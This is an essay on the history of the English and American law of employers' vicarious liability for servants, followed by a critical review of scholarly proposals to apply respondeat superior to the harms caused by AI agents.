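# Master and Servant Law as a Model for Liability for AI Agents

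## How masters came to answer for their servants, 1400 to 1800

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out tasks with limited human involvement. If one harms a stranger, say by sending his money to the wrong account, the stranger cannot sue the system, which is not a person in law and owns nothing. Some legal scholars therefore propose that whoever develops, deploys or uses an AI agent should answer for it as an employer answers for an employee. (The word "agent" here comes from computing and does not imply agency in the lawyer's sense.)

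The rule proposed as a model for AI agents comes from the law of master and servant, the older names for an employer and a worker under the employer's control. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligence or fraud, for which the injured person can sue for damages. Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong, based on a relationship with the wrongdoer and requiring no proof of one's own fault. Its best-known form is *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), which makes an employer liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of employment, or the "course of employment" in English cases. A master is one kind of principal, a person on whose behalf and under whose control an agent acts.

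The rule that masters answer for their servants is newer than its Latin wording suggests. Between 1400 and 1800, English judges went from asking what a master had commanded to asking what the servant's job could be taken to authorise, and they gave several reasons for doing so.

### Fire, inns and bad wine

In *Beaulieu v Finglam* (1401), a man sued his neighbour because a fire had spread from the neighbour's house and burned his own. He relied on the "custom of the realm", which obliged a householder to keep his fire safely. Markham, one of the judges, said that a householder must answer for his servant and his guest. If either of them sets a candle on a beam, and it falls into the straw and burns both the householder's house and his neighbour's, the householder must pay the neighbour. The defendant's counsel objected that it was against all reason to blame a man who was not at fault, since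 a servant's negligence was not the master's doing. He added that the defendant would be ruined, because twenty others would sue over the same fire. Chief Justice Thirning replied that it was better for the defendant to be ruined than for the law to change for his sake. Markham did say that a householder owes his neighbour nothing if an outsider sets fire to the householder's thatch against his will.

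The candle was already a stock example. In *Berden v Burton* (1382), translated in the Ames Foundation's *The Old Personal Actions*, the court agreed that if I lodge in your house and my candle falls on the straw, you can sue me. Markham used the same example but made the householder liable instead of the person who placed the candle. His householder is as liable for guests as for servants, which suggests that liability came from his charge of the house and had little to do with employment.

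Innkeepers were in a similar position. In 1367 thieves broke into a room at Walter Lassels's inn in Huntingdon and robbed a royal official of his belongings and £9 of the king's money. Lassels pleaded that he had been away in Essex, and his ostler, William of Stamford, pleaded that the room had a good lock. Both lost, and the court set the sum at £15. Chief Justice Knivet cited an earlier decision that an innkeeper must answer "for himself and his household". When the official then asked for an order to imprison the two men until they paid, Knivet refused because they were liable by law but not at fault. His distinction between compensation and punishment, drawn a generation before *Beaulieu*, is a fair answer to counsel's protest.

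The rule for sales was different. *Caunt's Case* (1430) concerned unwholesome wine that a servant had sold. In argument, counsel asked whether a master is liable if his servant takes an unsound horse to a fair and sells it. Martin, one of the judges, agreed that he is not, because the master did not tell the servant to sell to that buyer. If the servant sells to a particular person by the master's command and contrivance, the sale is the master's own and the buyer can sue him. On this view, a general instruction to sell was not enough to make the master liable.

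Historians disagree about how these cases fit together. John Henry Wigmore, an American law professor, argued in the 1890s that early law held masters broadly liable for their servants and that the command test later narrowed this liability. In *The Basis of Vicarious Liability*, Laski (1916) called Wigmore's medieval evidence "hardly decisive". He found no general rule in Bracton, a thirteenth-century treatise, or in the Year Books, the medieval law reports, and he attributed the apparent forerunners to special duties. The fire and inn cases support Laski, since householders and innkeepers owed their duties in those roles rather than as masters. So does Swain's (2019) point in *A Historical Examination of Vicarious Liability* that vicarious liability was not traditionally available in trespass, the ordinary action for direct and forcible injury.

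Still, the records often don't show who did the damage, because a defendant could plead not guilty and the jury could give a verdict without explaining it. Swain notes that a special verdict, in which the jury set out what happened, sometimes revealed this. After a fire in August 1288 destroyed a manor and £200 of goods, the owner sued two of his lodgers, Herbert of Pinn and his son John. The jurors reported that John had wanted to put out a candle fixed to a post, but Herbert's steward would not let him and then went off while Herbert lay asleep. The pleadings alleged only the "foolishness and lack of care" of Herbert and John, so it is unclear whether the claim against Herbert was for his own carelessness or his steward's. There may be many more cases like this one, in which a master paid for damage done by a servant and the clerk had no reason to record it.

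### Household and statute

A master in this period had more power over his servants than the word "employer" suggests. Many servants lived in his house and, as members of the household, were subject to his discipline much as his children were. The state also regulated the relationship. After the Black Death, the Statute of Labourers (1349) controlled wages and compelled people to serve, and Elizabethan legislation continued to regulate labour in later centuries.

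Lawyers took all this for granted. In *Watkins' Case* (1425), a dispute over an unbuilt mill, counsel said that a labourer could sue for his pay even if the parties had never agreed on a wage, because the statute set one. Opposing counsel gave the example of a servant who refused an order to go out with the cart, and Martin, who had also sat in *Caunt's Case*, accepted that the master could sue the servant, since the refusal was a departure from service. So the master's control rested on more than the parties' agreement. Holding the head of a household to account for the people in it would have seemed less strange then than it does now, though few judges gave that as their reason.

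### Chief Justice Holt

The general rule took shape in the decisions of Sir John Holt, who presided over the Court of King's Bench from 1689 to 1710. *Vicarious Liability* (Wicke, 2012) treats *Boson v Sandford* (1691) as the first common law decision on the subject. A shipper sued some of a ship's part-owners after the shipmaster's negligence let water damage his goods. Holt reasoned that the owners took the freight and employed the shipmaster, and that whoever employs another answers for his care to all who make use of him. The shipper still lost, because the court treated the liability as resting on something close to a contract with all the owners together, and he had not sued them all. Such a basis for liability suits a customer, but it does not obviously help a passer-by who has had no dealings with the owners or the shipmaster.

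*Turberville v Stamp* (1697) did involve a neighbour with no such dealings, but accounts differ on what burned. In Comyns's report, reproduced as *Turberville v Stamp In BR*, the defendant lit a fire to burn off stubble in his field, and it spread and burned the plaintiff's "clothes" in the field next door. In another contemporary report, which appears in Swarbrick's index of cases, *Nuisance* (2018), the fire burned the plaintiff's heath. Neither report mentions a burned house, though some modern summaries do. The index has another entry under the same name about a haystack that caught fire by itself, but those are the facts of *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837).

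Servants hardly came up in the argument in court. The plaintiff had won his verdict, and Serjeant Gould, for the defendant, tried to stop the judgment by arguing that the custom of the realm covered fires in houses but not in fields. The judges replied that a man owes the same care for both, although a sudden wind would excuse him. According to Comyns, the plaintiff claimed that the defendant himself had lit the fire, and the court mentioned servants only in passing, adding that the defendant "ought to be answerable" for his servants' carelessness as well as his own. Later lawyers quoted a fuller passage from Lord Raymond's report. Laski observed that Holt's doctrine drew much of its strength from remarks made *obiter*, on points the court did not need to decide, and this looks like a good example.

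In Lord Raymond's version, the master is liable even without having given an express command if the servant lit the fire "in the way of husbandry and proper for his employment". Because the fire was for the master's benefit, "it shall be intended [presumed], that the servant had authority from his master".

Holt did not require an express command, which removed the obstacle in *Caunt's Case*. "Proper for his employment" has to describe the kind of task and not the way the servant did it, because no servant is employed to burn carelessly. Burning stubble is a farm servant's work, so the master answers when the servant does it badly. The master's benefit makes the presumption believable, because a farmer gains from a cleared field and a court may suppose that he wanted it cleared. Holt still held that a master pays for what he authorises, but he made authority much easier to find. The passage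 leaves open whether the master is liable if he had forbidden the fire, or if the servant lit it for purposes of his own. It keeps Markham's exception, under which a master owes nothing when a stranger sets fire to his house.

Holt applied the same reasoning to a dispute in town in *Jones v Hart* (1699). A customer had pawned goods with a pawnbroker's servant, and when he came back with the money, the servant told him that the goods were lost. Holt allowed an action against the pawnbroker and compared the case to accidents in the street. Lord Raymond's short note of two such accidents survives under the title *Anonymous*. In one, a carman's servants ran over a boy and maimed him. In the other, servants drove their master's cart into another cart and spilled a pipe of sack, a large cask of white wine, into the road. Both masters were liable. Holt said in *Jones* that a servant's act is his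 master's act where the servant acts by the master's authority. He applied that condition in *Middleton v Fowler*, also of 1699, where a stagecoach driver lost a passenger's trunk. The owners of the coach did not have to pay, because they charged for carrying people and not luggage, and taking charge of the trunk was no part of the driver's authority.

*Hern v Nichols* is hard to reconcile with any of this. A merchant's factor, or overseas commercial agent, had cheated a buyer over the quality of some silk without the merchant's knowledge. Holt held the merchant civilly but not criminally liable. Somebody had to lose by the deceit, he said, and it was more reasonable that the loss should fall on the man who had trusted the deceiver than on a stranger. Nobody could sensibly presume that the merchant had authorised the fraud, so Holt was now choosing between two innocent people. Laski objected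 that this explains too little, because "all torts are not deceits". His counterexample is a railway gatekeeper who in good faith waves someone across the line at the wrong moment.

In *Lane v Cotton* (1701), Holt's three colleagues outvoted him and held that the postmasters general did not have to pay for bills stolen from a letter in the post office.

### Where Holt's rule came from

Wicke argues that masters' liability in English law has Roman origins. Under noxal liability, the head of a Roman household had to pay for the wrongs of his slaves and children or hand over the culprit. Separate rules made shipmasters and innkeepers liable for theft and damage by their staff, whether slave or free. English Admiralty judges had trained in Roman law and applied the shipmaster's rule, and Holt also knew Roman law well. Wicke therefore thinks it is no coincidence that the first common law decision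 concerned a ship. He also sees Roman influence in Holt's remark in *Turberville* that a master is indictable if his servant throws dirt into the highway. Roman law had a special action against the occupier of a building from which something was thrown or poured into the street.

The argument is persuasive for *Boson* but weaker for *Turberville*, because the duty to guard one's fire had been English custom for three centuries by then and an indictment for fouling the highway was ordinary English procedure. Laski instead explained the new rule by commerce. He quoted Wigmore's description of it as an effort to fit the law to "the expediency of mercantile affairs", and he thought Holt was responding to an age of growing corporate enterprise. But Laski also admitted that "we may barely guess" at Holt's motives, and Holt did not mention enterprise in his recorded words about a stubble fire.

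Swain warns against reading modern rationales into these cases. He gives the example of Lord Toulson, who in the UK Supreme Court in 2016 found in them something like non-delegable duties (duties that a person cannot escape by giving the work to someone else) and perhaps enterprise liability, the idea that a business should bear the losses its activities cause. The warning applies to Laski as well. Holt spoke of authority, undertakings and who should lose by a fraud, and any single theory drawn from him leaves out some of that.

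### Holmes's fiction and Blackstone's account

In two 1891 articles called *Agency*, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes offered a single theory of the law, that it rested on the fiction that master and servant were one person. He argued that this fiction began with the Roman head of household and his slaves, and outlived the conditions that had made sense of it. He thought the law looked so irregular because common sense had limited the fiction in some places. Laski thought that the historian F. W. Maitland had already "slain" Holmes's idea. He also repeated Wigmore's complaint that Holmes took most of his illustrations from West's *Symboleography*, a book of legal forms whose ties to Roman law make it poor evidence of English thinking.

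Holt's decisions mostly count against Holmes too. If master and servant were one person, courts would not need to presume that one had authorised the other, and *Hern* only makes sense if the merchant and his factor are two people, one of them innocent. The supposed identity also did not extend to criminal law, where a master was liable only if he had authorised the act. The phrasing in *Jones v Hart*, and above all in Blackstone, does support Holmes.

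Generations of English and American lawyers learned the subject from William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, whose first volume came out in 1765. Blackstone placed master and servant among the great relations of private life, beside husband and wife and parent and child. He wrote that the master answers for what the servant does by his command, "either expressly given, or implied", and he read implied commands broadly. If a tavern servant sells a customer bad wine, the master is liable even if he never ordered a sale to that person, because letting the servant draw and sell wine amounts to a general command. In *Caunt's Case*, which had nearly the same facts, the master was not liable.

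Blackstone reasoned that an innkeeper was liable if his servants robbed a guest, because failing to provide honest servants implied consent to the robbery. He noted that a master's liability for things thrown from his house into the street agreed with Roman law. He explained all these rules on the ground that the law treats the servant's wrong as the master's own. Later writers call this the master's tort theory. They contrast it with the servant's tort theory, under which the wrong remains the servant's and the master only has to pay for it.

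By then, masters were largely no longer liable for fire, the harm with which this history began. In the reign of Queen Anne, Parliament barred actions against people in whose houses a fire began by accident, reasoning that their own loss was punishment enough. A servant whose negligence started the fire had to forfeit £100 to the victims, and one who could not pay went to a workhouse for eighteen months' hard labour. Blackstone still used the older rule to illustrate the limits of a master's liability. Under that rule, a master was liable if his servant tended the hearth carelessly and the neighbour's house caught fire, because the servant was in his service at the time. A servant who set a house alight while walking down the street with a torch was not in his master's immediate service and had to pay for the damage himself.

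## From course of employment to modern respondeat superior

After 1800, courts heard many more cases like Blackstone's servant with the torch, most of them about carts, coaches and railways. They had to decide when a servant was acting outside his employment. Holt's test of presumed authority was of little help when a servant had gone somewhere he wasn't sent or done something his master had forbidden.

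### Detours, frolics and forbidden acts

In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a cart knocked down the plaintiff as he walked in Bishopsgate Street, in the City of London, and broke a bone in his leg. His witnesses swore that the driver was Morison's servant. Morison's witnesses swore that the cart went only between Burton Crescent Mews and Finchley and never into the City. The plaintiff's counsel suggested that both accounts could be true, since the servants might have strayed from their route on the way back from Finchley or taken the cart to visit a friend when nobody needed it. Modern summaries often present the visit to a friend as fact, but it is only counsel's guess in the report reprinted in Wambaugh's *Cases on Agency* (1896).

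Baron Parke told the jury that Morison was liable if his servants were on his business and made a detour to see a friend, even against his implied commands, but not if they had taken the cart without permission or if the driver was "going on a frolic of his own". The jury awarded £30. Parke had asked them to keep the sum reasonable because the master was guilty of no offence and only "responsible in law". Knivet had said something similar about the innkeeper in the 1360s.

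The difference between a detour and a frolic is one of degree, and judges soon disagreed about where to draw the line. In *Sleath v Wilson* (1839), a coachman who had been told to stable the horse near Leicester Square instead drove miles out of his way to deliver a parcel for his wife, and hit an old woman. Justice Erskine held the master liable because he had entrusted the coachman with the carriage. In *Storey v Ashton* (1869), the Queen's Bench rejected that reasoning and held that a wine merchant was not liable for his carman, who had finished his deliveries and then set out on a clerk's private errand. Laski complained in *The Basis of Vicarious Liability* that nobody could say when a carter stopped driving for his master and began driving for himself, since a "small detour" is small only in relation to the day's journey.

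Deliberate harm caused more difficulty. In *McManus v Crickett* (1800), Lord Kenyon held that a master was not liable when his servant purposely drove into another carriage. A New York court took the same view in *Wright v Wilcox* (1838), where a driver whipped up his horses while schoolboys were climbing onto the wagon, and a wheel ran over one of them. Justice Cowen said that if the driver meant to throw the boy off, the act was "a departure from the master's business". The problem with this rule is that it protects the master from liability when the servant behaves worst.

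The English courts largely gave it up in *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862). The company had given its drivers a card with the instruction that they "must not on any account race with or obstruct another omnibus". One driver waited for a rival omnibus to catch up, then pulled across the road in front of it, injuring a horse. He said he was paying the other driver back for doing the same to him. Baron Martin told the jury that the company was liable if the driver had acted in the course of his service and for what he believed to be its interest, but not if he had acted for a purpose of his own. The jury found for the plaintiff and awarded £35.

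Five of the six judges who heard the appeal upheld the verdict. Justice Willes thought the card immaterial, because the law is "not so futile" as to let a master escape liability by giving his servant secret instructions. He also reasoned that the company employed the driver to compete with other omnibuses for passengers, and that cutting in front of one was a bad way of doing that. Justice Byles added that employers could plead disobedience in ninety-nine out of a hundred cases of reckless driving. Justice Blackburn was more careful about the limits, saying that a footman might think it in his master's interest to drive the coach, but driving is not a footman's job.

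Justice Wightman's dissent had some support in the facts, since the driver had admitted to spite and the company had told him not to obstruct other omnibuses. But the appeal concerned only the judge's directions, and the jury was entitled to find that the driver had mixed motives. Four years later, the highest court of Massachusetts adopted a similar rule in *Howe v Newmarch* (1866), where a man had tried to keep a baker's driver off the sidewalk. If the driver went at the man so that he could continue delivering bread, the baker was liable even though the driver acted on purpose.

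### Independent contractors and control

A master was liable for the torts of servants, but usually not for those of independent contractors, who were hired to produce a result by means of their own choosing. The leading case is *Quarman v Burnett* (1840). Two ladies owned a carriage but hired the horses and a driver from a stable-keeper. The driver wore their livery, and the horses bolted while he was in their house returning the livery hat. A jury awarded nearly £200 for the damage, but the Court of Exchequer set the verdict aside. Parke, who gave the judgment, said that the person liable is the one who chose the servant for his skill, could dismiss him and could give him orders, which in this case was the stable-keeper. If the ladies were liable, he thought, a customer would also be liable when a shopman carrying her purchase home carelessly hurt someone on the way.

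Parke left an exception for the ladies' own conduct. They would have been liable if they had taken over the management of the horses or ordered the man to drive in the particular way that caused the damage.

In *Martin v Temperley* (1843), the defendant had hired two barges that by law only licensed watermen could navigate. When the barges sank another boat, he argued that he was not the watermen's master because he could not choose them freely. Justice Coleridge answered that the defendant had selected the men from the licensed class, paid them, set them to his own work and controlled them while they did it. The court distinguished earlier cases in which a shipmaster had to take the first pilot who offered himself.

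In *Lawrence v Shipman* (1873), an American arbitration, the same test favoured the hirer. Two landlords in Hartford, Connecticut, hired a mason to build a stone wall under one side of their building. He dug out a second stretch of foundation before he had filled the first, and the whole building collapsed onto the tenants' goods. Judge Seymour held that the mason was a contractor, and that the landlords therefore did not have to pay, because he had agreed to a fixed price for a fixed result, practised a recognised trade and took no directions about his methods. The tenants had shown that the mason owned nothing, so a judgment against him would have been worthless. Seymour said this might matter if the job was naturally dangerous to others and the hirer had used a bankrupt contractor as a shield, but he did not think this job was naturally dangerous.

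Control over methods became a weaker guide to who was an employee as employers hired people who knew more about the work than they did. A hospital, for example, cannot tell a surgeon where to cut. Courts therefore asked whether the employer had the right to give orders, and looked at other facts, such as who supplied the equipment and who stood to profit.

Courts also limited, on policy grounds, when workers could recover from their own masters. In *Priestley v Fowler* (1837), a butcher's servant sued over an accident with his master's van and lost. In *Farwell v Boston and Worcester Railroad* (1842), a Massachusetts court denied damages to an engine driver hurt by another employee's carelessness. Under this fellow-servant rule, a workman could be denied recovery for an injury even when a passer-by could recover. Courts reasoned that the workman had accepted the risks of the job.

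### Whose wrong is it?

The master's tort theory and the servant's tort theory usually lead to the same judgment, but they can lead to different ones when the servant has a personal defence. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a husband and wife worked for the same employer, and she fell through a trapdoor he had carelessly left open. At that time a wife could not sue her husband for such an injury. If an employer only takes on the servant's liability, the wife should lose, because her husband was not liable to her. If the law treats the husband's act as the employer's own, she is suing for the employer's carelessness, and her marriage is irrelevant. The Court of Appeal held the employer liable, and Lord Justice Denning relied on the master's tort theory. A supporter of the servant's tort theory can still accept the result by arguing that the husband wronged his wife and the law only barred her from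 suing him.

Nineteenth-century judges mostly spoke as Denning did. In *Hutchinson v York, Newcastle and Berwick Railway* (1850), Baron Alderson reasoned that a servant driving his master's carriage is an instrument the master has set in motion, so the servant's act is really the master's. In *Bartonshill Coal Co v Reid* (1858), a Scottish mining case, Lord Cranworth relied on the maxim *qui facit per alium facit per se*, "he who acts through another acts himself". Both were fellow-servant cases in which the employer won, so the judges were explaining a liability they did not impose. Laski thought the maxim useless as an explanation. He argued that it is accurate when a servant carries out an order but cannot explain why a master is liable for an act he forbade.

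The House of Lords chose the servant's tort theory in *Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas's NHS Trust* (2006). An employee who said his manager had bullied him sued under the Protection from Harassment Act 1997. He sued the trust that employed them both, though the trust itself had harassed nobody. The Lords held that an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee's breach of a statutory duty placed on the employee, which makes sense if the wrong remains the employee's and the employer is liable for it. In *Torts in the House of Lords Again*, Stevens (2006) called the decision right but regretted "some unfortunate loose dicta". The following year he defended a version of the master's tort theory in a book, so the decision did not settle the debate among scholars.

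### Why should the employer pay?

If the wrong is the servant's, courts need another reason to hold the master liable. In *Limpus*, Willes reasoned that an injured person had virtually no remedy against an omnibus driver, so there ought to be one against somebody who could pay. Thomas Baty, an English lawyer whose book *Vicarious Liability* (1916) attacked the doctrine, examined nine proposed justifications and concluded that the real one was the employer's deep pocket. He thought this unjust and harmful to industry. Laski, who defended the doctrine, agreed that the ability to pay was a poor reason for it, since it is not the law's business to see that debtors are solvent. Ability to pay also fails to explain why the master in particular should be liable. A rich passer-by could pay too, as could the ladies in *Quarman*, who were not held liable.

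Control and deterrence make a better argument for the master's liability. Jeremy Bentham wrote that liability turns the master into "an inspector of police, a domestic magistrate", with a reason to learn his servants' characters and watch what they do. The French jurist Pothier had said that it makes masters choose their servants carefully. Laski objected that most plaintiffs do not allege a careless choice, but this only partly answers Pothier. A plaintiff outside the business can rarely prove bad hiring or slack supervision, and an employer who pays in every case has a reason to improve his hiring and supervision without that proof. The argument is strongest when the worker is judgment-proof, because the threat of a lawsuit does little to make him careful. It also fits the contractor rule, at least where the hirer has no say over how the work is done.

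Another justification is that employers can spread losses. An omnibus company can insure itself and add the premium to its fares, so that thousands of passengers each pay a little and no victim is ruined. Laski described the same mechanism in workmen's compensation, where the public eventually pays through higher prices. But people who hire contractors can buy insurance too, so this does not explain why employers are liable for employees but not for contractors. In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), Lord Reed also denied that insurance was a principled reason for liability, since employers insure because they are liable.

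The enterprise risk argument is that a business that creates a risk for its own ends should pay for the resulting harm. The English jurist Frederick Pollock had earlier argued that business is hazardous and that those who go into it should therefore be liable. An American appeals court applied the idea in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v United States* (1968). A drunken sailor returning to his ship turned some valves on the wall of a drydock and flooded the dock. He was not serving the Coast Guard's purposes in any ordinary sense, but Judge Friendly held the government liable because damage by seamen returning drunk from shore leave was a risk characteristic of its activity.

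Of these reasons, enterprise risk explains the scope of employment best. Rivalry between drivers is a hazard of running omnibuses for profit, so the company in *Limpus* is liable. An employer is not liable when a man steals its cart to see a friend, because he could have stolen anyone's cart. But judges can stretch the word "characteristic" as far as they like. Laski proposed that courts drop the fiction of implied authority and openly apply public policy to the facts of each case. He was right about the fiction, since no bank authorises its manager to commit fraud, but his proposal gives judges little help in deciding whether a carter who leaves his route is still in the course of his employment.

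### The American and English tests

In the United States the usual starting point is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, though it does not bind them. Section 7.03 separates direct liability, where the principal is at fault, from vicarious liability. As Wicke explains, a company that trains its staff badly is directly liable, and one whose employee breaks a sound company rule may be vicariously liable.

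Section 7.07, printed in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), treats an agent as an employee if the principal directs how he does the work, or is entitled to direct it, even if the work is unpaid. Employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or engage in conduct that the employer has the right to direct, but not when they pursue an "independent course of conduct" that they do not intend "to serve any purpose of the employer". This is Parke's idea of a frolic with an explicit test of the employee's purpose added, and it is hard to say what would count as such a purpose in an AI agent.

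Arizona's Supreme Court used a test of this kind in *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012), where an employee on a work trip caused a crash while driving back to his hotel from dinner. The employer was not liable because it did not control how he spent his evening, and his dinner did not further its business. Because of the same emphasis on purpose, American employers are often not vicariously liable for sexual assaults by their staff, although some states use broader tests.

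English courts, by contrast, widened employers' liability. For most of the twentieth century they used a formula from John Salmond's 1907 textbook, under which an employer was liable for acts it had authorised and for wrongful ways of doing them. The formula suited cases of careless driving, but it did not fit *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), in which the warden of a school boarding house had sexually abused boys in his care, because the abuse could not sensibly be called a way of looking after them. The House of Lords held his employer liable on the ground that the abuse was so closely connected with the job it had given him. McIvor, a legal scholar, described this and the decisions that followed it as a "dramatic expansion" of employers' liability. The expansion reached its height in *Mohamud v Wm Morrison Supermarkets* (2016), in which the supermarket was liable for a petrol station attendant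 who followed a customer to his car and beat him up.

Four years later the Supreme Court limited vicarious liability in two judgments on the same day. The first involved Morrisons again. An internal auditor with a grudge had published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, which he had been given to pass to the company's accountants. The court quoted Parke's "frolic" and held that Morrisons was not liable because the auditor was pursuing a vendetta. The second, *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants*, concerned a doctor accused of assaulting people whom the bank had sent to him for medical examinations. He was an independent contractor because he ran his own practice, charged for each report and could turn work down, so the bank was not liable. The case is indexed among those that cite *Quarman v Burnett*.

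The Supreme Court restated the law in 2023, in a case about a Jehovah's Witness elder who had raped a member of his congregation. A court first asks whether the relationship between the defendant and the wrongdoer is one of employment or akin to it. It then asks whether the wrong was so closely connected with what the wrongdoer had authority to do that it can fairly be regarded as done in the course of that role. The elder's relationship with the organisation met the first test, but the rape did not meet the second because he was not acting as an elder when he committed it.

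### The employee's own liability

Vicarious liability makes the employer liable in addition to the employee. In *Quarman*, Parke took it for granted that the victim could sue the coachman, and an employee today is still personally liable for his torts. Victims seldom sue the employee, because the employer is the one with money or insurance.

In theory the employer can then recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), which is unrelated to the school case despite the shared name, a lorry driver reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurers paid the father and then sued the son in the company's name. By three to two, the House of Lords held that the son had breached his contractual duty to take care and had to reimburse the company. The decision alarmed unions and employers. Insurers afterwards agreed among themselves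 not to bring such claims unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct, so the rule is rarely used, though it remains good law.

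## Proposals to treat AI agents as servants

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) proposed applying *respondeat superior* to AI, starting from the point that an AI system, unlike an employee, has no money of its own.

### Lior's argument

Lior classes AI systems as judgment-proof agents because they carry out tasks for people but can never pay for the damage they cause. Victims would instead claim against the person or company behind the system, whom she calls the principal. The principal would be strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay even if they had been careful. Classing AI systems as agents would not give them any rights or duties.

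Her main reason is that the threat of paying damages deters only people and companies. A victim can do little to protect himself from a harmful AI system, whereas the principal can train it better, monitor it, insure against accidents or leave it switched off. Bentham made much the same argument about masters. The argument applies to every AI agent because all of them are judgment-proof.

Strict liability also gives the principal a reason to consider how much to use the system. Liability in negligence depends mostly on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a defendant who did so pays nothing for accidents that still happen. Suppose a shopping centre runs its patrol robots with reasonable care, and each robot still causes £2,000 of injuries a year on average. If one more robot would save the centre £500 a year in wages, a negligence rule gives the centre no reason not to add it,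 because the injured shoppers bear the £2,000. Under strict liability the centre bears that cost, so it does better without the extra robot.

Such a rule might also discourage useful AI. Yavar Bathaee, another legal scholar, would therefore limit vicarious liability to AI that works autonomously in critical settings or is likely to impose the costs of its failures on others. Lior answers that nobody can draw this line clearly, because an opaque system can harm outsiders in any setting, and that weaker liability would give the industry less reason to improve. She shows that the line is hard to draw, but she doesn't show that the benefits of strict liability everywhere would outweigh the loss of the useful systems it would deter.

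Lior compares her model with others that treat AI systems as products, animals or children. She would let a victim who can prove a product defect sue on that ground and add a claim against the principal. She argues that the other comparisons all describe the same situation, in which a wrongdoer cannot pay the victim and a human must. But if the owner of a tiger is already strictly liable for the harm it does, it is not obvious what the comparison with servants adds. Lior says that readers who reject the comparison should still accept strict liability.

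Another rival model is Roman slavery. Some writers on robots favour it because of the *peculium*, a fund with which a slave could run a business and which could limit the master's liability. Under a similar rule, the owner of an AI agent would risk only the money set aside for it. Lior thinks agency law can serve the same purpose without a comparison that many people would find offensive.

### Who is the principal?

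Lior considers two ways to identify an AI system's principal. The first, drawn from Israel's Agency Law of 1965, is to ask who gave the system the task it was doing when it caused the damage. Under that law, an agent's authority covers whatever the task reasonably requires. The second, drawn from the American *Restatement*, is to ask who was best able to monitor, supervise and guide the system.

She prefers the second. A human servant has a life outside his work, but an AI system is at somebody's service from the moment it is switched on, so no single task defines the relationship. The threat of liability also does the most good when it falls on the person with the most control, since he can choose between spending money on better training and paying for accidents.

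The two tests can easily give different answers. A user who tells an AI agent to book a flight has assigned the task, but the developer and the deployer usually have far more control over how the agent does it. Under Lior's preferred test, the user would therefore often not be liable. The test resembles Parke's reasoning in *Quarman v Burnett*, where the ladies decided on the journey but the stable-keeper had chosen the driver and could dismiss him.

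Lior does not want legislators to name the principal in advance, because control varies from case to case. She expects courts to look mostly to designers, programmers and manufacturers while a technology is young, and more often to owners and operators as its use spreads. If someone hacks the system, she would treat the hacker as the principal. Because hackers are usually hard to find, she would hold the designer or manufacturer liable, reasoning that an owner can do little to prevent hacking.

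This flexibility weakens her argument from incentives. A company takes precautions against liability it expects to bear, but under her test it may not learn that it was the principal until after the accident.

When several parties share control, Lior would make them jointly and severally liable, so the victim could collect the whole sum from any of them. In one of her two examples, a security robot runs over an infant in a shopping centre's car park. The centre is the principal if it owns the robot, chooses its route and can monitor it remotely. The designer or programmer is a second principal if it already knew of the malfunction and failed to update the software. But a designer who ignores a known malfunction is negligent, so fault helps decide who the principal is in this example, although Lior's rule is supposed not to depend on fault.

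Her other example is a hiring algorithm that discriminates. A technology company that chose the criteria and acted on the results is the sole principal, even if it could not have predicted the discrimination. If the algorithm came with the criteria built in, she sees a better case for the company sharing liability with the algorithm's creators.

Lior cites several legal codes in support of joint liability, but the provisions she quotes from Louisiana and France concern what several principals owe the agent they share, not what they owe a stranger whom the agent injures. A better practical argument for joint liability is that a victim can't be expected to know how a developer and a deployer have divided control.

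### Must anyone have done wrong?

*Respondeat superior* makes an employer liable only if the employee committed a tort. If a van driver is taking proper care and a child runs out in front of him, neither he nor his employer has to pay. Lior does not require the AI system in her examples to have committed a tort. Her principal could therefore owe more than an employer does, because he would also pay for accidents that a careful person could not have avoided.

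Huberman's *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2021) proposes holding the deployer liable even if the deployer was not at fault, but only when the machine's outward behaviour falls below the standard of a reasonable person. If a self-driving car missed a stop sign and hit a pedestrian, the court would ask whether a reasonable driver would have noticed the sign and avoided the collision. Nobody would have to prove what was wrong with the software, which would be expensive and require expert witnesses.

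Huberman illustrates the point with three crane accidents borrowed from the legal scholar Ryan Abbott. In the first, a human operator misjudges the drop-off point and lowers a steel frame onto a passer-by. In the second, the operator does everything right, but the crane is defective and tips over. In the third, a computer operates the crane and misjudges the drop-off point. Current law treats the third case like the second, as a case of a defective product. Abbott thinks it should be treated like the first, because the computer has taken over the operator's job and made the same mistake.

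For this purpose, Huberman puts autonomous machines in a legal category of their own, as agents without legal personhood. A machine's act can make its deployer liable, but the machine has no legal obligations and nobody can sue it. He concedes that this is a legal fiction and takes no position on whether machines have intentions.

Huberman is less definite about who the master is. His "deployer" may be the machine's user or owner, or the companies that design, make and sell it. He sees an argument for choosing the user, whose purposes the machine serves, and another for choosing the designer and manufacturer, who built in its behavior. He leaves the choice to policy. That is a large omission in a theory of who should pay, since the choice could determine whether a private motorist or a car manufacturer is liable.

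Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would hold corporations liable for their algorithms. The law already treats what employees do as the corporation's own conduct, because the corporation controls their work and benefits from it. In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), Diamantis argued that the same reasons apply to a corporation's algorithms. In *Employed Algorithms* (2022), he turned those reasons into a test, under which a corporation "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefits from it. The corporation should then be liable, in civil and criminal law, as it would be for a human employee. As under *respondeat superior*, a civil claim would not require the corporation itself to be at fault.

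The control requirement may let some companies escape liability. A small firm that rents a chatbot and can change little about it benefits from the chatbot but hardly controls it. The test also does not cover a private person who runs an AI agent from home. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria that any model of vicarious liability for algorithms should meet, including good outcomes and realistic prospects of adoption, and concludes that most of the available models fail them.

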